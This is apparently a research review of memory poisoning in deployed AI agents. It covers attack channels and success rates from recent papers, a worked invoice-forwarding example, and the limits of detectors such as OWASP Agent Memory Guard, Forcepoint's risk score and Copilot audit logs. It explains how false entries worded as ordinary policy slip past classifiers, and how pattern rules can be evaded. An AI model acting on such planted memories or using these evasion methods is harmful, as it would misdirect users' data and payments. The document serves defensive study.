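# Detecting memory poisoning in deployed AI agents: what current tools miss and what forensic evidence can establish

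## How agent memory works and how it gets poisoned

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task by calling tools, for example to read a mailbox, search the web, edit a file or send a message. The model on its own retains nothing between sessions, so developers attach a store. Agent memory is the information that an agent saves there in one session and can read back in a later one, so that a user who once asked for invoices in euros does not have to ask again. Memory poisoning means getting a false or hostile entry into that store to steer the agent's later behaviour.

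Dash, Ge and colleagues point out in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) that one successful write can be enough to poison an agent's memory. Security researchers have demonstrated such writes on commercial products, including Google's Gemini. But most of the measurements come from 2026 preprints and workshop papers that tested attacks on simulated agents, and it is uncertain how far the rates they report apply to deployed agents.

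### From write to action

A memory entry is one stored item. Dash and colleagues distinguish factual entries (preferences, policies and things learned about the user's world), experience entries (records of past tasks and their outcomes) and procedural entries (saved steps that the agent loads and follows when a matching task comes up). Agents also store summaries of long conversations in memory. Many agents search a shared document store as well, such as a company's files, and a false page there can have the same effect as a false memory entry.

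Agent memory software varies a good deal. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) compared five open-source systems: Mem0 extracts facts, A-MEM keeps linked notes, Graphiti builds a graph of entities and relations, Letta arranges memory in levels, and Memora links facts to the episodes they came from.

A little notation covers all of them. Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, write M for the store, a set of entries m₁ to mₙ. When a query q arrives, the system retrieves some subset of the store, R(q, M), and the agent produces its output from the query and that subset together:

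y = f(q, R(q, M))

The output y includes any tool calls. An investigator who has kept q and y, but not the memory entries R(q, M) retrieved for that query, is missing the only input through which a poisoned entry can affect the output.

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to decide what enters M at the write step. Either the model itself calls a memory tool, or a separate memory manager reads the conversation and selects what to keep. The manager may run only after the conversation, when the agent has already processed any hostile text in it.

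Memory systems merge, compress and rewrite stored entries, and drop some. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) notes that when a system distils a poisoned entry into a general lesson, the lesson may gain retrieval priority and look more authoritative than the original entry.

Memory systems commonly retrieve entries by similarity. They turn the query and the entries into vectors that represent their meaning and return the entries whose vectors are closest to the query's. What an operator can see depends heavily on whether the agent has to request memory. OpenClaw, one of the two agents that Dash and colleagues attacked, retrieves memory only when the agent calls a search tool. The other, HERMES, copies a snapshot of its memory into the system prompt at the start of each session. In this second design, called implicit retrieval, the surrounding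 software puts entries into the prompt, and the agent makes no tool call that a monitor could record.

### A forwarded invoice

Yang and colleagues describe a case in which an email contains a false claim that the user wants outgoing invoices also sent to a certain outside address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may store the instruction as a preference and apply it to every later invoice, long after the email has left its context.

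Suppose the email arrives on 2 March and the user next sends an invoice on 13 April. The log lines below are illustrative, because products record these events differently and some record only part of them.

| Step | Date | What a log might hold |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 2 March | Session 118: the agent calls the mail tool; the result includes a message from an outside sender |
| Write | 2 March | New entry m412, type "preference": user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to an outside billing address; source: session 118 |
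| Storage | 19 March | The memory manager links m412 to m97, a genuine preference about invoice format |
| Retrieval | 13 April | Session 164: query "Send the March invoice to the client"; retrieved: m97, m412 |
| Action | 13 April | Two calls to the mail tool, one to the client and one to the outside address; both succeed |

None of these lines looks alarming by itself. The write records a preference, which is what memory is for, and the action follows a stored preference. The source field identifies only the session, so if the agent read forty emails on 2 March, the log doesn't show which one led to the write.

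Researchers who control the whole system can follow the chain more closely. In *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) established writes by comparing the stored state before and after a session and by checking traces of the write tools. They established retrieval from context records and retrieval traces, and action from the agent's outputs and tool calls. An ordinary operator may have less evidence. Tan and colleagues observe that systems do not always log the retrieved set, in which case an auditor has to reconstruct it by rerunning the retrieval. The accuracy of that reconstruction depends on the copy of M used, and M has usually changed since the original retrieval.

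The poisoning in the invoice case can also spread beyond the first entry. After session 164, the memory manager may store a record of the completed task, including the forwarding. The store would then hold two entries that point to the outside address, and deleting m412 alone would leave the other in place. Yang and colleagues found that, depending on the memory system, between 18% and 40% of the later sessions that retrieved poison drew at least partly on entries written or altered after the original poisoning, even with attack text that wasn't tuned to the system.

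### The ways in

Much recent research concerns hostile text in material that the agent reads during normal work, such as web pages, documents, emails and tool results. The attacker only needs to get the text into something the agent will open, which doesn't require an account or contact with the victim.

Attackers can also poison memory through ordinary queries. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, poisoned three kinds of agent this way with an attack they call MINJA. On average, 98.2% of their attack queries left a malicious record in memory, and those records led the agents to produce the attacker's reasoning in 76.8% of later test queries about the chosen victim. The attack requires all users to share a memory bank, so that the agent can retrieve one user's records when answering another.

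Earlier work assumed an attacker with more access. In *AgentPoison*, Chen et al. (2024) planted entries in the long-term memories and knowledge bases of three agents, designed so that a trigger in a later query would retrieve them. They report an average attack success rate of at least 80% with less than 0.1% of the store poisoned. Dong and colleagues object that this assumes the attacker can write to the store directly, which outsiders often cannot do.

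The place where hostile text comes from does not settle how it gets written. Dash and colleagues, whose benchmark is called MPBench, therefore sort writes by what sets them off and who decides the content. They find four write channels:

- An explicit instruction: text in the input tells the agent to store something, and the agent stores it as told.
- A standing policy: the system prompt asks the agent to save whatever is relevant or useful, and the model judges what qualifies.
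- Compaction: when the context window fills up or the session ends, the software has the model summarise the history into memory.
- Experience turned into procedure: the agent finishes a task and saves the steps as a reusable skill.

The invoice email could enter memory through any of the first three channels. If it includes the words "remember this", the explicit channel applies. If it only states where invoices go, the standing policy may save it. In a long session, it could also end up in the summary without anyone having evaluated it.

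The same paper defines six classes of attack as well as the channels. It calls an attack strong-signal if its text contains wording or structure that a classifier could recognise, and weak-signal if the text reads like legitimate content. The table gives the share of test cases in which the false content reached memory and, among those, the share in which it influenced the agent's response in a later session.

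| Attack class | What reaches memory | Channel | Signal | Written, OpenClaw / HERMES | Followed later, OpenClaw / HERMES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command insertion | A stated instruction to remember something | Explicit instruction | Strong | 18.3% / 42.7% | 44.2% / 86.3% |
| Conditional command insertion | An instruction that waits for a routine "yes" from the user | Explicit instruction | Strong | 67.9% / 76.0% | 13.8% / 92.8% |
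| Salience-driven compaction poisoning | A claim that seems important because it recurs | Compaction | Strong | 45.1% / 85.2% | 11.3% / 69.9% |
| Policy-conformant fact injection | A falsehood worded as a fact or a policy | Standing policy | Weak | 8.3% / 64.5% | 5.9% / 42.1% |
| False precedent insertion | An invented record of a past success | Standing policy | Weak | 31.7% / 73.3% | 11.7% / 35.5% |
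| Skill-procedure insertion | A saved procedure with a hostile step in it | Experience to procedure | Weak | not applicable / 58.3% | not applicable / 61.7% |

The difference between the two agents' results is more informative than either result by itself. Both agents ran the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so Dash and colleagues attribute the difference to the design of HERMES, which writes to memory more freely and then loads it into every session. The individual results are less reliable because, for domains such as email and web browsing, the benchmark supplied the hostile text as a labelled block of external data, whereas a deployed agent would have fetched it through a tool. Dash and colleagues also leave out shared memory stores and attackers who act as users, so their six classes do not cover a MINJA-style attack.

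### What the delay changes

Prompt injection, a related and better-known attack, also consists of hostile text that a model treats as an instruction. It usually lasts only one session. The agent reads a malicious page and does something it should not, but the next conversation is unaffected. Xie and colleagues treat persistence as separate from the source of the injection: an injection may come directly from a user or indirectly through outside content, and either kind may stay within its session or carry over into later ones.

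A memory poisoning attack can fail at each step. On a simulated agent modelled on OpenClaw, with five language models and 486 cases, Xie and colleagues found that hostile content reached persistent state 77.4% of the time (they count files and application data as well as memory). Of the content that got that far, 86.3% came back into the model's context in a later session, and 64.6% of what came back changed the agent's behaviour. Overall, 41.9% of attacks succeeded from start to finish. Attacks on facts succeeded in 73.6% of cases, attacks on what the agent does in 35.5%, and attacks on preferences in 6.8%. The invoice entry is worded as a preference but redirects an action, so it is unclear which of the two lower rates applies to it.

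Memory poisoning is hard to detect because the evidence is spread over time. A filter can inspect the email on 2 March, but no harm has occurred yet. A monitor can record an invoice going to a second address on 13 April, but by then the user's request is clean and the hostile text is no longer in view. As Lin and colleagues put it, a check that looks at one turn at a time cannot observe both ends of the chain. Schneider (2026), a security consultant, adds in *Memory poisoning in AI agents* that starting each conversation with a clean context, a standard remedy against prompt injection, does not help because the memory store persists by design. He also notes that an operator who does not know that an incident began months ago cannot work out its extent.

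The later session may also look normal. In *MemHarmBench*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) built cases close to the invoice example. In one, an imported note makes an agent name the wrong recipient in an expense summary after the note is gone. They looked only at runs in which the injected rule had already entered memory. In 55.71% of those runs, averaged over four pairings of agent and model, the agent adopted the attacker's value, completed the user's task and showed no anomaly in how it worked. Monitoring for failed tasks or erratic behaviour would have missed these runs.

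The problem in those runs was authority. Wang and colleagues distinguish the right to supply information from the right to set rules. A supplier may tell the assistant its own bank details, but it may not decide where the user's invoices go. If a memory entry keeps the rule but not the sender, it lacks the information that would have shown the sender had no right to set that rule.

### Measuring attacks and detectors

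The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the agent does what the attacker wanted, but not all authors use the term this way. Dash and colleagues use it for the share of trials in which the false content reached memory, whether or not the agent acted on it. The two rates can differ widely. Pulipaka and colleagues got false entries written to memory in up to 99.8% of attempts on GPT-5.5. In their end-to-end estimates for conversational tasks with a separate memory manager, the agent did what the attacker intended in 41.0% to 73.9% of cases, depending on the model.

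The measured success rate also depends on whether it counts tasks or runs. Yang and colleagues filled the memory systems with around fifty sessions of harmless conversation before poisoning them. With Memora, the agent then carried out the attacker's aim in 5.3% of later tasks, and at least once in 45.2% of runs. The per-run rate is more relevant to an operator who worries about even a single leaked invoice.

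Dwell time is how long a poisoned entry stays in memory before it is removed, measured in time or in number of sessions. If someone deletes m412 on 20 April, its dwell time is 49 days. Residual risk is the risk that remains after accounting for all safeguards in place.

For detectors, the detection rate d is the share of poisoned cases that a detector flags, and the false-positive rate f is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Neither tells an analyst how much to trust a given alarm. That is precision, the share of flags that are correct, and it depends on the base rate b, the share of all cases that really are poisoned:

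precision = (d × b) / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

Of the four detectors that Dash and colleagues tested, PromptArmor, which uses a large language model as its judge, had the best balance between catching poison and avoiding false alarms. Its detection rate was 67.67% and its false-positive rate was 1.00%, which gives a precision of 98.5% on a test set that is half poisoned. If an assistant reads 100,000 items and only 100 are poisoned, a detector with the same rates catches about 68 of them, misses about 32, and flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless items. Precision falls to about 6%, so an analyst has to review roughly sixteen alarms to find one real case.

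A reported rate of zero needs similar care, because zero events in n independent trials are still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 3/n. If an event has true probability p, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, since ln 20 ≈ 3. Fifty rewordings of one query count as fewer than fifty trials because they are not independent.

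Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag any query that might carry a risk. For a shopping agent, it flagged 53 of 135 attacks and none of 50 harmless queries. With only 50 harmless queries tested, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 6%. At that rate, if one query in a thousand were an attack, fewer than 1% of the flagged queries would be attacks. With the same prompt, GPT-4o flagged 34 of 50 harmless queries to an agent that handles hospital records.

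## What deployed detection tools and standards cover

The tools available today mostly inspect text as it enters memory, or the message that delivers it. They are best at detecting commands, leaked passwords and tampering with fixed settings. A false preference in ordinary wording, such as entry m412 in the invoice case, has few of the features they check for. They show much less of what happens later, when the agent retrieves an entry and acts on it. The published tests are too small to establish how often the tools raise false alarms.

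### ASI06 and AML.T0080

Two widely used threat catalogues cover memory poisoning. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, lists it as ASI06, Memory & Context Poisoning, in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, released on 9 December 2025 according to Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation in the United States, lists it as AML.T0080, AI Agent Context Poisoning, in *ATLAS* (2020), a regularly updated catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems.

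ATLAS splits AML.T0080 into two sub-techniques. "Memory" covers changes that persist across future chat sessions. "Thread" covers hostile instructions that stay in one chat thread and affect the rest of it. These can affect several people if they share the thread, for example in a Slack channel. Changes to an agent's configuration files have a separate entry, AML.T0081. One incident can therefore fall under two or three entries, and counting incidents by AML.T0080 alone will miss some.

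Neither catalogue gives operators much help in building a detector. The ATLAS entries describe the attack but contain no detection guidance. MITRE also runs D3FEND, a catalogue of defences that links attacks to countermeasures through the files, messages and other digital objects ("artifacts") involved in an attack. Its page for MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* technique lists no artifacts yet.

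ATLAS does include a mitigation called Memory Hardening (AML.M0031). PromptRiskDB, a third-party copy of the catalogue, summarises it as three kinds of control: authenticate and validate memory updates from outside the agent, check the meaning of retrieved memories before the agent acts on them, and monitor memory so that someone can clean up poisoned entries. The operator still has to decide what to check a retrieved memory against. For m412, the obvious choice would be the user's real wishes, but the system may know those only from memory.

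OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), by the co-lead of the ASI06 entry, argues that stored context deserves the same scrutiny as credentials and execution paths. *OWASP ASI06*, a summary by the security vendor PointGuard AI, recommends more specific measures: validating content on write, separating memory by user and tenant, scoring provenance, letting unverified entries decay, and having a person review high-risk recalls.

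Some of these would have helped in the invoice case with the right settings. An expiry period shorter than 42 days would have removed m412 before the agent used it on 13 April. Human review would have caught it if the operator had classed invoice recipients as high-risk. Provenance scoring would have had little information to use, since the entry's source field gave only a session number.

### OWASP Agent Memory Guard

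OWASP also publishes Agent Memory Guard, an open-source package that serves as a reference implementation for ASI06. The package sits between the agent and the memory store and screens every read and write. OWASP explains how it works in its description of version 0.2.2, released in May 2026.

The guard first protects values that should never change, such as a user's ID. It computes a SHA-256 hash of each value, a short fingerprint that changes if any character does, and checks later values against that baseline. This reliably detects edits made to the store without going through the agent. It doesn't detect m412, because the agent wrote that entry itself through the normal route and there was no earlier value to compare it with.

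Pattern detectors then check the content for typical prompt-injection wording, secrets and personal data, writes to protected keys, entries of unusual size, and values that change suspiciously fast.

A policy file in YAML, a plain-text configuration format, maps each finding to one of four actions: allow, redact, quarantine or block. The sample policy blocks injection wording and any write to a protected key, redacts secrets, and quarantines oversized entries. Its default action is "allow", so an entry that triggers no detector goes into memory. Entry m412 would probably be stored this way. Only the personal-data detector might flag it, if that detector counts an email address as personal. The policy would then redact the address, which would stop the forwarding by accident but also remove billing addresses from genuine entries.

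Finally, the guard logs every decision in a structured record and can take snapshots of the store that let an operator restore an earlier state. Removing the poison this way requires knowing which snapshot predates it. If the operator in the invoice case discovered m412 on 20 April and restored a snapshot from before 2 March, the rollback would also remove seven weeks of genuine entries.

The OWASP project tested Agent Memory Guard on 55 cases that its developers assembled by hand: 40 attacks and 15 harmless samples. The guard caught 37 of the attacks, flagged none of the harmless samples and took a median of 59 microseconds per check. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* gives the detection rate for each category and explains the three misses. Readers can work out the number of cases in each category from these details.

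| Category | Cases | Flagged | Reason for misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection and protected-key tampering | 23 | 23 | None missed |
| Leakage of sensitive data | 12 | 10 | Two access tokens were slightly longer than the fixed length in the pattern |
| Unusual size | 5 | 4 | One entry of 58,913 bytes fell just under the 64 KB limit |
| Harmless samples | 15 | 0 | Not applicable |

Seventeen of the 40 attacks involve leaked secrets or oversized entries, which are real problems for a memory store but have little to do with false entries that steer later behaviour. Every test also started with a fresh guard and no history. Vaishnavi Gudur, who leads the project, told Help Net Security that in production a second check, for tenfold growth in an entry, would have caught the oversized one. That may well be right, but testing without history also leaves out poisoning that builds up over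 several sessions.

Zero false alarms in 15 harmless samples is consistent with a true false-positive rate of up to 18% (the 95% upper confidence limit). The reported precision of 100% comes from a test set in which 73% of the cases were attacks. Suppose instead that one write in a thousand is poisoned and that the guard catches 92.5% of those. About 0.5% of its flags would be correct if its false-positive rate were 18%, and about 48% if the rate were 0.1%. Fifteen harmless samples are too few to distinguish between these rates. It would take about 300 without a false alarm to bring the upper limit down to 1%.

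Attackers can also read the rules, because the code is public. Gudur described the detectors to Help Net Security as a first layer. Some of them should still work against attackers who know the rules. The protected-key check depends on where a write is going, so rewording the content does not evade it, and an altered value will always fail its hash comparison. Text matching is easier to evade, since an attacker can encode or disguise the text. In June 2026 the project was still planning adaptive evasion tests, which use attacks written by someone who knows the rules.

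pepy.tech's *agent-memory-guard*, a page of download statistics, lists later releases of the guard, with four in the 0.3 series and version 0.4.0 on 28 October 2026. In a GitHub announcement, *OWASP Agent Memory Guard*, the project claims that version 0.3.0 detects 94.2% of attacks on the AgentThreatBench benchmark when its machine-learning component is on. The earlier figure of 92.5% came from a different test, so the two results don't show that the guard improved, and a detection rate alone doesn't measure precision. Adding a trained component may help with wording that the rules miss, though tests have found failures in trained classifiers too. One user replied to the announcement that production experience shows the need for a further defence against memories that get past the scanner.

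Many users also seem to be on the older code. According to pepy.tech, version 0.2.2 accounted for 48.2% of downloads over the last quarter. Downloads are only a rough guide to what people run because they include automated builds. An operator should still check which version an agent uses before relying on results for a later one.

### Forcepoint's risk score

The security company Forcepoint has proposed a different kind of check, which scores an entry on its source and subject as well as its wording. Faizan, in *Beyond Prompt Injection*, describes a gateway that holds each candidate entry and adds up risk points before it reaches long-term storage. An entry with a high score may be rejected, quarantined, marked as untrusted or put to the user for confirmation. The score has five components:

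- Source: an internal wiki counts as low risk, a chat channel as medium, an unknown web page as high. The proposal gives no point values for these.
- Wording that tries to set future behaviour, such as "from now on": 30 points.
- A contact, domain or vendor that the organisation has not dealt with before: 30 points.
- A conflict with an existing entry: 40 points.
- A sensitive subject, such as payment instructions, bank details or security contacts: 20 points.

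This scheme is more likely to flag m412 than a search for injection wording, because the memory manager has probably paraphrased the email and phrases like "from now on" may be gone. The outside billing address is new, which adds 30 points, and the entry concerns payments, which adds 20. It gets no points for conflict, because the existing entry m97 is about invoice format. The total is 50 points plus whatever the source adds. Faizan labels an example entry with 70 points "High Risk" but does not say what the threshold should be.

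A genuine new supplier would get the same 50 points, so both cases would have to go to the user, who can tell them apart. Whether this works depends on how often users get such questions and how carefully they answer them.

Faizan also publishes sample code with a simpler score. It adds 25 points for each of four wording patterns and 25 more if the user has not confirmed the entry, and the agent refuses to rely on entries that score 50 or more. One pattern includes the word "booking", so an unconfirmed note that the user prefers a window seat when booking flights would score 50 and be treated as risky. Faizan calls the code a proof of concept that is likely to change, so it would be unfair to judge the whole idea by it, but he reports no detection rate or false-positive rate for either version. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* objects that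 scoring makes poisoning harder but doesn't change how an agent treats an entry that gets through. Faizan partly anticipates this by suggesting, as a later extension, that entries be checked again at retrieval.

### What users and administrators can see

Filters will miss some entries, so it matters what people can look up afterwards. Microsoft describes this in fair detail for Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office work.

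In a June post, Microsoft (2026) says that classifiers inspect content for prompt injections and remove them before anything enters memory. Copilot is also designed to check every explicit memory write with Task Adherence, which compares the tool call with what the user was trying to do. This check seems well suited to catching an email that contains an instruction to remember something when the user only wanted a summary. Microsoft mentions it only for explicit writes, and it is unclear whether anything similar covers facts that the system picks up by itself.

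Copilot also records memory updates in the organisation's audit logs. Security analysts can query a field called MemoryUpdated in Defender and Sentinel, Microsoft's tools for investigating security events, and combine it with their other data. Microsoft says it aims to trace the whole path from the content Copilot processed, to what it stored, to how the memory influenced later interactions. A February post by Microsoft (2026) explains where users can find their saved memories. The two posts contain only part of the information an investigator needs.

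| Question | What Microsoft describes for Copilot |
|---|---|
| What is in memory now? | Users can view and delete saved memories in the settings; administrators can search for and remove AI-related data with eDiscovery, the tool for legal and compliance searches |
| When did memory change? | An audit event records the update |
| Did the user get a notice of the change? | Neither post mentions one |
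| Which content led to the change? | Part of the traceability goal |
| Which later answers or actions used the entry? | Part of the traceability goal |

In the invoice case, an analyst would find the 2 March update in such a log and could then search the mail logs for messages the assistant processed shortly before it. The session's forty emails would still leave many candidates, but this is much better than having no date. The 13 April payment is harder to connect, because Microsoft describes linking a stored entry to a later action as a goal.

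Alerting on the MemoryUpdated field alone would not work either, because memory changes whenever the assistant learns a genuine preference, and nearly every alert would be a false alarm. The field is more useful when combined with a suspicious event, such as the user opening a message from an unknown sender just before the update.

Microsoft's February post says that most AI assistants have a settings page where users can view stored memories. A user who already suspects poisoning can easily check this page to confirm it. Other users will discover poisoning there only if they open the page and recognise the false entry, and TechRadar notes that many never look. Even a careful user might read "forward invoices to the billing address" six weeks later and assume they had asked for it. The page also shows only current memories, not what the agent retrieved on an earlier day.

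Other vendors' products may differ from Copilot in their features, so an operator choosing an assistant or an agent platform can ask the vendor the five questions in the table. If the vendor keeps no record of retrievals, an operator who controls the surrounding software can log them in that software.

### How the known cases came to light

The best-documented real-world attempts come from companies that wanted publicity. In a February post, Microsoft reported 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies, all legitimate businesses, in more than a dozen industries. The prompts tried to get an assistant to remember a company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. The companies placed them behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites and in similar links. Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a prefilled prompt that asks for a summary and includes the instruction to remember.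 Microsoft traced the trend to ready-made tools marketed to website owners as a way to get more mentions in AI answers.

Microsoft found these attempts by reviewing AI-related links in 60 days of email traffic. It identified them from the delivery link, whose address contains the whole prompt in readable form. It did not find them by searching stored memories, and its figures don't establish how many memories changed. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier.

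The post's detection advice relies on the same signal. Microsoft provides search queries for links in emails and Teams messages that point to an AI assistant and contain words such as "remember", "trusted" or "citation". Another query, for customers who use its Safe Links service, finds users who clicked. A match means that the assistant's memory for that user could have changed, and someone has to open the memory list to check.

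These queries take little effort and are worth running, but they have limits. They would miss a link whose prompt words the same request differently. They would also flag a harmless link whose prompt is about computer memory, since "memory" is one of the keywords. They cover at most 30 days of raw events, so if a user had clicked such a link on 2 March and the effect appeared on 13 April, the click would already be out of range. They would also miss hostile text inside an email or a document, as in the invoice case, because that kind of attack doesn't need a link.

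In the other well-known cases, researchers found the weakness by attacking the product themselves. The co-lead of ASI06 describes one case, which Cisco researchers called MemoryTrap, in Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code. A developer copied a code repository, the agent offered to install missing packages, and the developer agreed. Hostile content then reached the agent's persistent memory, its global hooks (scripts that run automatically at certain points) and, through the system prompt, a highly trusted layer of instructions. The effect carried over to other projects and survived a restart. After Cisco reported the weakness, Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50.

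An integrity check might have caught something here, because hooks and configuration files rarely change and a hash comparison would reveal an unexpected edit. The same comparison is much less informative for memory files, which are supposed to change. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Cisco researcher Idan Habler adds that untrusted data becomes very hard to trace once a system has mixed it with trusted data, and that one poisoned item can spread to other users or subagents.

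The remaining cases also come from researchers. Unit 42 (2025), the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated memory poisoning through indirect prompt injection on Amazon Bedrock Agents. Microsoft's June post draws on cases that Johann Rehberger, Håkon Måløy and Gal Zror reported to the company. These researchers knew what they had planted and where to look for it, so their success is weak evidence that an operator would have noticed the same attack from the logs.

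### How widely attackers use it

David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT security company Conscia, told the magazine IT Pro that attackers do not yet use memory poisoning broadly and that researchers have done most of the demonstrations (O'Flaherty, *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, 3 November 2026). The July 2026 release of ATLAS is consistent with his view. In it, MITRE rates AML.T0080 and both sub-techniques "Demonstrated", which means in research or controlled environments, according to insidejob's copy of the catalogue, *AI Agent Context Poisoning*. MITRE rates some other techniques against agents, including data theft through an agent's tools, "Realized".

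That rating doesn't quite match Microsoft's findings, since Microsoft filed the promotional links under AML.T0080 as something it had observed in practice. This may be because Microsoft confirmed attempts but not lasting changes to customers' memories, or because MITRE hasn't revised the entry in response to the findings.

Kasabji may well be right. Attackers have simpler methods that work within one session, and the high success rates in research may not carry over to real deployments. According to a January 2026 paper on health-record agents, cited by TechRadar, the success rates for MINJA, which attacks through ordinary queries, were measured under idealised conditions.

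But the absence of known attacks is weak evidence while so few operators could recognise one. Let q be the chance that a successful poisoning is recognised and made public. By the same reasoning as in the 3/n rule, the lack of public reports is compatible with up to about 3/q independent cases. If q were one in a hundred, there could have been around 300 cases without a single public report. Nobody has measured q, but it is probably low for an assistant without a retrieval log, where the user sees a normal answer and the hostile text arrived weeks earlier.

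Simulations give some support for this. A researcher describes work with Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary on 2,614 simulated attack sequences in Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*. Attacks that drifted slowly or waited for a trigger could evade checks on individual steps until their effects appeared in later interactions. An organisation that reviews incidents one session at a time could miss these attacks and record none.

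The kinds of attack people have counted also depend on the signal they used to find them. Microsoft found businesses promoting themselves because their instructions were readable in links that passed through email. A criminal who wanted to redirect invoices would have good reason to avoid leaving such a trace. Microsoft's 50 prompts are therefore good evidence that companies try to influence assistants' memories, but the number of covert attacks is still unknown. For a better estimate, operators would need to examine stored entries in a random sample of deployed agents and publish both how many they checked and how many they found poisoned.

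## Screening memory entries before the agent uses them

Researchers have proposed checks that go beyond the pattern rules in today's tools. Some assess an entry by itself, using a trained classifier or a language model as judge. Others compare it with other memories or with the user's past queries, and the most recent predict how the entry would affect the current task. Operators can run these checks when the agent writes an entry or when it retrieves one. Lin and colleagues find that work on defences has concentrated on retrieval.

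These methods catch many attacks of the kinds their developers tested, but they are much worse at catching false entries that read like genuine ones. If poisoned entries are rare, even the better detectors would raise far more false alarms than correct ones.

### Reading an entry by itself

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) report a discouraging result for trained classifiers against an attack they call Semantic Norm Drift, in which a false company policy enters a shared document store and agents then follow it. Their main concern is that investigators then blame the model, but they also measured how well existing filters work.

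Their simulated system has three agents that produce financial or medical reports. The first looks up the policies that apply, the second summarises the obligations, and the third writes the final report. They share one store with 90 genuine background documents, and each agent receives the three documents closest to its query. The researchers added one false policy at a time through the normal upload route. Each false policy was meant to get an identifier, such as a customer or patient number, into reports that should not contain it.

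These 70 entries, 50 financial and 20 medical, read like ordinary policy. Three annotators who did not know the study's purpose rated the machine-generated entries for plausibility and for how concerning they seemed, but did not rate the ones the researchers wrote. The paper's description of the concern ratings is inconsistent, presumably by mistake, because low scores mean "highly concerning" yet the inclusion rule keeps entries with low scores.

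Four classifiers checked each entry at upload and when each agent retrieved it, then checked the finished report. ServiceNow trained one of them, AprielGuard, on memory poisoning and other attacks on agents. The other three look for harmful content or adversarial prompts more generally.

| Classifier | Developer | Flagged at upload | Flagged at retrieval | Flagged in the finished report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
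| AprielGuard | ServiceNow | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Granite Guardian | IBM | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LlamaGuard 3 | Meta | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| WildGuard | Allen Institute for AI | 14.3% | 0% to 4.5%, depending on the query | 30% |

AprielGuard flagged nothing in 508 checks, 340 in this experiment and 168 in a follow-up that ran for up to 20 sessions. According to the abstract, none of the four classifiers detected anything, but the detailed results support this only for AprielGuard and Granite Guardian. Most of the flags from the other two were on the finished report, after the agents had already read the false policy.

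The 508 checks are much weaker evidence than 508 independent trials would be, because they cover only 70 different entries. By the 3/n rule, zero in 70 is consistent with a true detection rate of up to about 4%. The researchers also required entries to pass the filters to be included in their collection. The result therefore shows that AprielGuard misses some poisoned entries that agents follow, but not what share of all poisoned entries it would miss.

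The same four classifiers flagged all five entries modelled on MINJA and all five modelled on AgentPoison. Five out of five is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 55%, but the contrast with the policy entries is still large. Ahad and colleagues attribute the contrast to the policy wording, though one of their controls makes this less certain for AprielGuard. When they gave the classifiers five blunt commands to include an identifier, WildGuard flagged four at upload, while AprielGuard and Granite Guardian flagged one each. AprielGuard may be poor at recognising this kind of request, however it is worded.

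Better training would help with entries that retain some trace of the attack, but not where a false entry has the same text as a genuine one. *MemLineage* (2026) makes this point about entries that an agent derives from hostile material, which are authentic summaries of what the agent read and cannot be distinguished from harmless summaries without provenance. Entry m412 in the invoice case is an example. The memory manager would also write "User wants outgoing invoices forwarded to an outside billing address" if the user really had asked for it.

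### Comparing an entry with other memories

A detector can get more information by examining several memories together. The best-known method of this kind is *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025). It is based on the observation that a planted record may do harm only in a specific context, which makes it hard to detect by examining each record alone.

*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026), which uses A-MemGuard as a baseline, describes how A-MemGuard screens the memories an agent retrieves for the current query. For each memory, A-MemGuard generates the reasoning that would follow from relying on it. It then measures how far each line of reasoning diverges from the rest and removes the memories behind the outliers. It also saves the faulty reasoning as a "lesson", which the agent can consult before later actions.

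A consensus check requires enough honest memories on the same point to form a consensus. *MemForm* (2026) notes that the check is undefined for a single record, so its version skips validation in that case. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that the check fails once poisoned entries outnumber honest ones, because the poisoned entries then form the consensus.

In the invoice case, the agent retrieves two entries. Reasoning from m97 leads to a certain invoice format, and reasoning from m412 leads to a second recipient. These results differ, but with only two entries, neither is in the majority. This is probably common in a personal assistant's memory, where a user's preference may appear only once, so a true preference can look as unusual as a false one.

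Published measurements of A-MemGuard differ widely. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that it stops more than 95% of attacks and reduces throughput by about 15%. However, the survey describes it as checking memory updates before the system saves them, while other accounts say it runs at retrieval. Ahad and colleagues found that A-MemGuard blocked 8 of 10 legitimate regulatory documents and detected only 7 of 14 attacks.

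Those samples are very small. The 95% confidence interval is 44% to 97% for the share of legitimate documents blocked, and 23% to 77% for the share of attacks detected. Even a 44% rate of blocking legitimate documents would make the method unusable for a store of company policies. But Ahad and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the method's validators looking for openly adversarial wording. That explanation fits poorly with a method that compares lines of reasoning, so their version may have differed from the original in important ways.

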